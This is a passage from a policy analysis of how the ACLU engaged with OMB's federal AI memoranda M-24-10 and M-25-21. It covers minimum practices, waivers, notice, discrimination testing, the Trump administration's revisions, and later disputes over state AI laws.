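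The ACLU cited an analysis of predictive policing in Plainfield, New Jersey. Journalists compared more than 23,000 predictions by a program called Geolitica with reported crimes, and fewer than 100 matched on both place and type of crime. Neither unreported crimes nor deterrence by patrols is likely to explain a success rate below half a percent. In New York, a lawsuit revealed that police had trained a tool on arrest records that state law required them to seal. A judge ordered them to stop, and the city appealed. The ACLU advised agencies to resist using predictive tools and joined calls to halt new ones until somebody proved them nondiscriminatory.

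Some commenters on OMB's draft had also wanted outright bans, including on predictive policing. OMB declined because it had already told agencies not to use AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. The agency that wants to use a tool therefore weighs its benefits and risks itself. The policing review ended with a joint report in December 2024 that offered "best practices" for facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Will change in the White House sound a different tune*.

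### Idaho's spreadsheet

Idaho used a formula to decide how much help people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities. The ACLU told OMB that the formula had cut some people's benefits by more than 30 percent without explanation. The state gave no notice that it was using the system, and when people challenged it, the state and its contractor claimed the workings were a trade secret. The ACLU of Idaho won in court and found that the system was a fairly basic Microsoft Excel spreadsheet that calculated benefits in hidden cells. Officials could not explain the results. Staff had "just brainstormed" the underlying models, and nobody had validated or audited them.

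OMB's draft would not have helped these people because Idaho is not a federal agency. The spreadsheet also might not count as AI.

The draft used a definition of AI from a 2018 defense law, which includes techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". Deciding how much care someone needs is arguably such a task. But OMB had added an exclusion for systems that follow only rules written by humans, a description that fits a spreadsheet of formulas. The ACLU asked OMB to confirm that the definition covered statistical models, and to remove the exclusion if it ruled out systems like Idaho's.

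It also had a federal example, a tool called PATTERN that the Justice Department uses to inform decisions about programs and release in federal prisons. The developers used machine learning to create PATTERN, but staff can work out a prisoner's score on paper by adding up points for about a dozen facts. PATTERN fits the term AI better than the spreadsheet does, because its developers derived the points from data. But both can do the same kind of harm, even if the arithmetic is simple.

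OMB kept the definition because the 2020 law that required the guidance uses the same one. It declined to add automated decision systems in general because some of them do not use AI. Under the final memorandum, no system is too simple to qualify, which strengthens the case for covering PATTERN, but systems that only follow rules written by humans are still excluded. OMB's position is consistent with the law, but it lets an agency avoid the safeguards by using a cruder tool, even if nobody has tested it.

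The other obstacle was that states administer Medicaid, even though the federal government pays for part of it. The ACLU gave other examples of federally funded local AI, including facial recognition cameras in public housing in Scott County, Virginia, and police surveillance tools bought with Justice Department grants. It suggested that Chief AI Officers could survey how states and localities used AI in federally funded programs, issue guidance, and look for existing authority to make rules. It also suggested that OMB could name particular programs that should follow the memorandum.

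OMB replied that federal grants were outside the memorandum's scope because the order and both AI laws focus on agencies' own use, though it encouraged agencies to consider the minimum practices when choosing criteria for awards. OMB's position was stronger here than on the intelligence agencies, since courts had already stopped one president from setting his own conditions for grants. But neither a survey nor guidance is a condition on a grant, so OMB could have asked agencies to find out what their money was paying for without requiring anything of the states.

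For Medicaid, that left the plan Biden had ordered from the Department of Health and Human Services. Idaho's system would fall within the plan's scope whether or not the spreadsheet was AI, because that part of the order refers to "automated or algorithmic systems".

### The ACLU's view of the final scope

On the day OMB issued the final memorandum, the ACLU praised the "appropriately broad" range of AI uses that OMB presumed to affect rights and safety, and the greater openness about waivers. But it said that exceptions for national security and law enforcement "significantly undercut" the protections. Intelligence agencies still lacked specific rules for their AI, the memorandum still contained the language on "sensitive law enforcement" information, and the safeguards still did not cover state agencies, even when they spent federal money.

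Venzke called the memorandum "an important step, but only a step". Venzke's statement did not mention the yearly totals for unlisted uses, which partly addressed the ACLU's concern about hidden police tools. OMB had given the ACLU almost nothing it wanted on intelligence agencies and the states, and Venzke urged policymakers to fill the gaps.

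## How far the safeguards bound agencies and whether they could last

The final memorandum set minimum practices for rights-impacting AI at the agencies it covered, some to complete before using a system and others to continue for as long as they used it. In its comments on the draft, the ACLU (2023) supported the core of these practices but worried mainly about how much freedom agencies had to decide that a practice did not apply to them.

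### The minimum practices

An agency first had to complete an impact assessment stating what the AI was for, what benefit the agency expected and how it would measure that benefit. If the agency couldn't quantify the benefit, OMB expected it to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. This comes close to what Venzke had wanted in October 2023. The agency also had to record whom the system would affect most, how it could fail and where its data came from. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, OMB told agencies not to use the AI.

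The agency then had to test the system in conditions as close as possible to real use. Agencies often buy software without access to the code, and in those cases they had to test it from the outside, for example by feeding it cases and checking the answers. An office that had not been directly involved in developing the system then reviewed the assessment and the test results. That office could be the Chief AI Officer's own, so the review was not independent of the agency.

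Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it for declining performance and for new effects on people's rights. Staff had to review and retest the system at least once a year. If the risks became unacceptable and the agency could not reduce them enough, it had to stop using the system "as soon as is practicable".

Agencies also had to check whether rights-impacting AI performed worse for some demographic groups, and OMB told them to look for traits that could stand in for race or age. An agency that could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination had to stop using the system to make decisions.

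The ACLU defended real-world testing with two examples from outside the federal government. One was a lending model that charged higher interest rates and fees to borrowers who had attended historically Black colleges. The model grouped colleges by the average test scores of incoming students instead of using their names, but the effect was much the same. An independent analysis found the disparity, and the ACLU thought real-world testing inside the company might have caught it before anyone took out a loan.

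The other example was a tool that a Pennsylvania county used to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Its score predicted whether the county would remove a child from the family within two years, not whether anyone had harmed the child. Staff who used the tool told researchers that children often went into foster care without any concern about abuse. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this problem, because the tool could predict removals perfectly and still fail to identify abuse or neglect. The ACLU therefore wanted agencies to listen to the people who would use a system before deploying it. OMB's final text tells agencies to take operators' feedback into account, and a footnote advises them to train AI on a target that represents the outcome they actually want.

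### How agencies could avoid the practices

A Chief AI Officer could waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The ACLU asked OMB to define these terms, give examples, and state that the ordinary difficulty of shutting down a harmful system did not justify a waiver. It also suggested time limits on waivers and review by an agency's civil-rights office or by OMB.

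OMB responded mainly with more transparency. Chief AI Officers would have to certify every year that each waiver was still valid, and agencies would have to publish a summary of each waiver with its justification. OMB left the terms undefined. Yearly certification also didn't limit how long a waiver could last, because the official who granted it could keep renewing it. OMB was much stricter with agencies that only needed more time. They had to apply to OMB for an extension, which could last no more than a year, and OMB would not renew it. An agency with a weak case for an extension therefore had some reason to give itself a waiver instead.

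Agencies could also avoid the practices by deciding that a system was not rights-impacting. The ACLU had praised the draft for covering AI that only influences a decision. It gave the example of software that assigns college students a risk score, which may shape an adviser's first impression of a student even though the adviser still makes the decision. The final memorandum narrowed this coverage by telling agencies to consider whether the AI's output was "a principal basis" for a decision, rather than "a basis", as in the draft. An agency that treated a facial recognition match as only a lead could now argue that the match was not a principal basis for any decision.

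OMB limited that argument for uses on its list of AI presumed to affect rights, which included facial recognition. To take a listed use out of the rules, an agency's Chief AI Officer had to personally document a risk assessment and report the decision to OMB within 30 days. The ACLU had wanted similar reports when an agency decided that a system was not AI, but only in borderline cases, because it accepted that reporting every such decision would overwhelm everyone. OMB's reporting duties for waivers and listed uses do not cover those decisions.

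Some commenters wanted OMB to approve an agency's budget only if the agency complied. OMB answered that it had several ways to oversee agencies and saw no need to commit to that penalty in advance. So the practices were mandatory, but agencies could not know what would happen if they ignored them.

### Notice, explanations and consultation

The final memorandum required agencies to tell people when the use of AI led to a decision against them, such as a denial of benefits, and to give them a way to contact the agency. The ACLU also wanted agencies to tell people before using the AI. Its example was a job applicant with a disability. If the applicant learns about the software only after it has contributed to a rejection, it is too late to ask for an accommodation.

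OMB refused to make prior notice a general rule. It said that government decisions vary too much for a "one-size-fits-all" requirement, and that other laws on notice still applied. In a footnote to the final memorandum, it said that agencies "should" give notice before AI takes an action that significantly affects someone, "wherever feasible". OMB's objection doesn't fully address the ACLU's proposal, which already let an agency skip prior notice if it showed that notice was impracticable. They disagreed mainly over who should have to justify an exception.

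The ACLU also wanted agencies to explain every adverse decision. It cited *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 Supreme Court decision holding that officials who cut off welfare benefits should state their reasons and the evidence they relied on. OMB told agencies to follow any existing duty to explain their decisions and did not create a new one. The lack of a new duty makes little difference to someone whom *Goldberg* already protects, but it matters more to people such as job applicants, who may have no other right to an explanation.

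The ACLU warned against treating consultation as a formality. It criticized a 2019 paper about workshops on a child-welfare scoring tool. Only 18 of the 95 participants came from families that the authorities had investigated, and most of the others worked for or with the agency. Participants worried about bias and about families' inability to dispute a score, but in the ACLU's reading, the researchers mostly recommended better messaging. The ACLU asked OMB to make agencies publish the feedback they received and say what they had done about it, as they do when they propose regulations.

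OMB still required agencies to consult affected communities but did not require them to publish the results. It also clarified that negative feedback would not by itself oblige an agency to drop a system, though the agency should do so if the feedback led it to conclude that the AI would do more harm than good. That is reasonable, since a few hostile comments shouldn't decide whether an agency keeps a useful system. But unless agencies publish the results, outsiders cannot tell whether they weighed the objections or ignored them.

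The draft had given agencies until 1 August 2024 to adopt the practices or stop using the AI. Many commenters thought this was too soon, partly because OMB had not yet written its rules on buying AI. OMB moved the deadline to 1 December.

### The revocation and the ACLU's appeal to OMB

The new deadline fell seven weeks before Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order the same day. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the revocation did not deal with what agencies had already done under the order, so OMB's memorandum stayed in force for the time being. On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It directed OMB to revise the memorandum to fit a policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance", according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum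 on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025).

On 6 March the ACLU (2025) and 12 other groups wrote to OMB's new director, Russell Vought, asking him to keep the inventories, the notices and the minimum practices. They argued largely in the administration's own terms, writing that harmful AI also wastes taxpayers' money and that the rules came partly from Trump himself. In his first term, Trump had signed an order creating the AI inventories and directing agencies to look for uses of AI whose benefits "significantly outweigh the risks", which is, if anything, a higher standard than Biden's "meaningfully outweigh".

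The inventories had also begun to provide useful information. Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge US executive branch to keep gov’t agency AI inventory* reported that the Department of Homeland Security's 2024 list included 18 rights-impacting uses in law enforcement and 18 in facial recognition, though some may fall into both groups.

The letter also argued that federal law required these protections. That argument is clearly right about the inventories, because the Advancing American AI Act requires each agency to prepare and maintain one. It is weaker for the minimum practices. The AI in Government Act required OMB to identify "best practices" for finding and reducing discriminatory effects, and OMB could arguably do that with a list of recommendations. The passage the ACLU quoted does not require an agency to notify anyone or stop using a harmful system.

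### The replacement memorandum

OMB replaced the Biden memorandum with a new one, M-25-21, on 3 April 2025, only four months after the deadline for agencies to follow the old minimum practices. In a White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said that agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The new memorandum combined rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, "high-impact AI", and gave agencies a year to document that they were following its own minimum practices.

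The ACLU reacted fairly warmly, noting that agencies still had to test AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, provide human oversight and appeals, and stop using systems that were not safe or fair enough. Its main complaint was that OMB had removed the explicit duty to notify people of adverse decisions. Comparing M-24-10 with the text of *Memo 25-21* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, shows several other lost protections.

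| Subject | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waivers | Chief AI Officer may waive a practice that would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations; yearly certification and public summary | Same test, certification and summary |
| Taking a listed use out of the rules | Chief AI Officer decides after a risk assessment and reports to OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate agency official" decides and notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing; OMB can ask to see the decision |
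| Notice | Agency tells people about adverse decisions resulting from AI | No express duty |
| Discrimination | Agency compares performance across demographic groups | Agency assesses effects on civil rights and monitors for possible violations, with no express duty to compare groups |
| Opting out | Human alternative where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilot programs, when possible |
| Consultation | Agency consults affected communities | Agency lets users and the public send feedback, where appropriate |
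| Pilot programs | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the Chief AI Officer |

M-25-21 kept almost word for word the waiver rules, which had so worried the ACLU in 2023. The bigger change is that a more junior official can now decide that a listed use doesn't count as high-impact, without automatically reporting the decision to OMB. Agencies must still publish a summary of each such decision, so outsiders have some chance of spotting abuse.

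The loss of notice also weakens the appeals that OMB kept. Other laws usually ensure that people are told when they lose their benefits, but they may not learn that software played a part. They might then use an appeal to correct their own paperwork when the mistake was in the software.

The weaker rules on discrimination may matter just as much, although the ACLU's statement did not single them out. An agency can consider civil rights and still miss a disparity if nobody compares results across groups. In the lending case, that comparison revealed the problem. The main text of M-25-21 also has no equivalent of the yearly totals for AI uses that agencies leave off their inventories.

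Some of the new rules are better. Under M-25-21, a named person must sign to accept the risk of each high-impact use and must see the independent reviewer's comments. This makes it harder for anyone involved to shift responsibility for the decision to someone else later.

Brookings saw continuity between the two memoranda, and Friedler (2026), in a law-review article on their history, wrote of the Biden memorandum's "lasting legacy". Those descriptions are fair for testing and impact assessments, but less so for the people affected by a decision, who lost the right to notice and most of the chances to opt out.

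The inventories and agencies' public compliance plans survived because Congress had required them. Testing before use and yearly certification of waivers also survived, although the statutory language that the ACLU cited did not explicitly require either. They may have remained because they fit the approach of Trump's first-term order. OMB could remove those two requirements with another memorandum. The AI in Government Act requires OMB to update its guidance periodically, so each new administration will have a chance to reconsider the rules.

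### State laws and Congress

The ACLU was much more hostile to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. By then the dispute had moved from how federal agencies use AI to whether states could regulate it. The administration argued that burdensome state rules would hold back American AI and waste federal money. The ACLU said the plan directed the Federal Communications Commission to review and potentially override state AI laws, and would cut off "AI-related" federal funding to states with robust protections.

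Venzke said that no statute authorized the president's action. He added that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a similar restriction on state laws from a major bill, and that 17 Republican governors had opposed that restriction. The vote is good evidence of what Congress wanted, but the lack of a statute is the stronger legal point. The limits on a president's power to set conditions for grants, which had been an obstacle to the ACLU's own proposals in 2023, now supported its position.

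Venzke also objected to a plan to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework for managing AI risk. He warned that this could "preclude" developers from considering discriminatory harms. That overstates the effect, because the framework is voluntary and companies can test for bias whether or not NIST mentions it. His concern about federal contractors is more persuasive. The plan called for them to supply only AI "free from top-down ideological bias". Whatever that phrase turns out to mean, a company that wants to keep its contracts might stop its systems from discussing race or gender frankly.

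In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration said that 50 different sets of rules made compliance too hard, especially for start-ups. Conflicting rules are a real problem for companies that operate nationally, but Congress could solve it by passing a national standard with its own protections. A successful lawsuit would remove a state's protections without replacing them.

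Congress could also have made the federal safeguards harder to undo. If a statute had required agencies to notify people of adverse AI decisions, OMB could not have dropped the requirement in April 2025. In its 2023 comments, the ACLU had urged Congress to revisit any legal limits that kept the safeguards from applying to intelligence and defense agencies. Senator Edward Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, introduced in September 2024, would have prohibited companies from using discriminatory algorithms in important decisions such as hiring and housing, and required independent audits. The bill expired without a vote when that Congress ended, less than three weeks before Trump revoked Biden's order.
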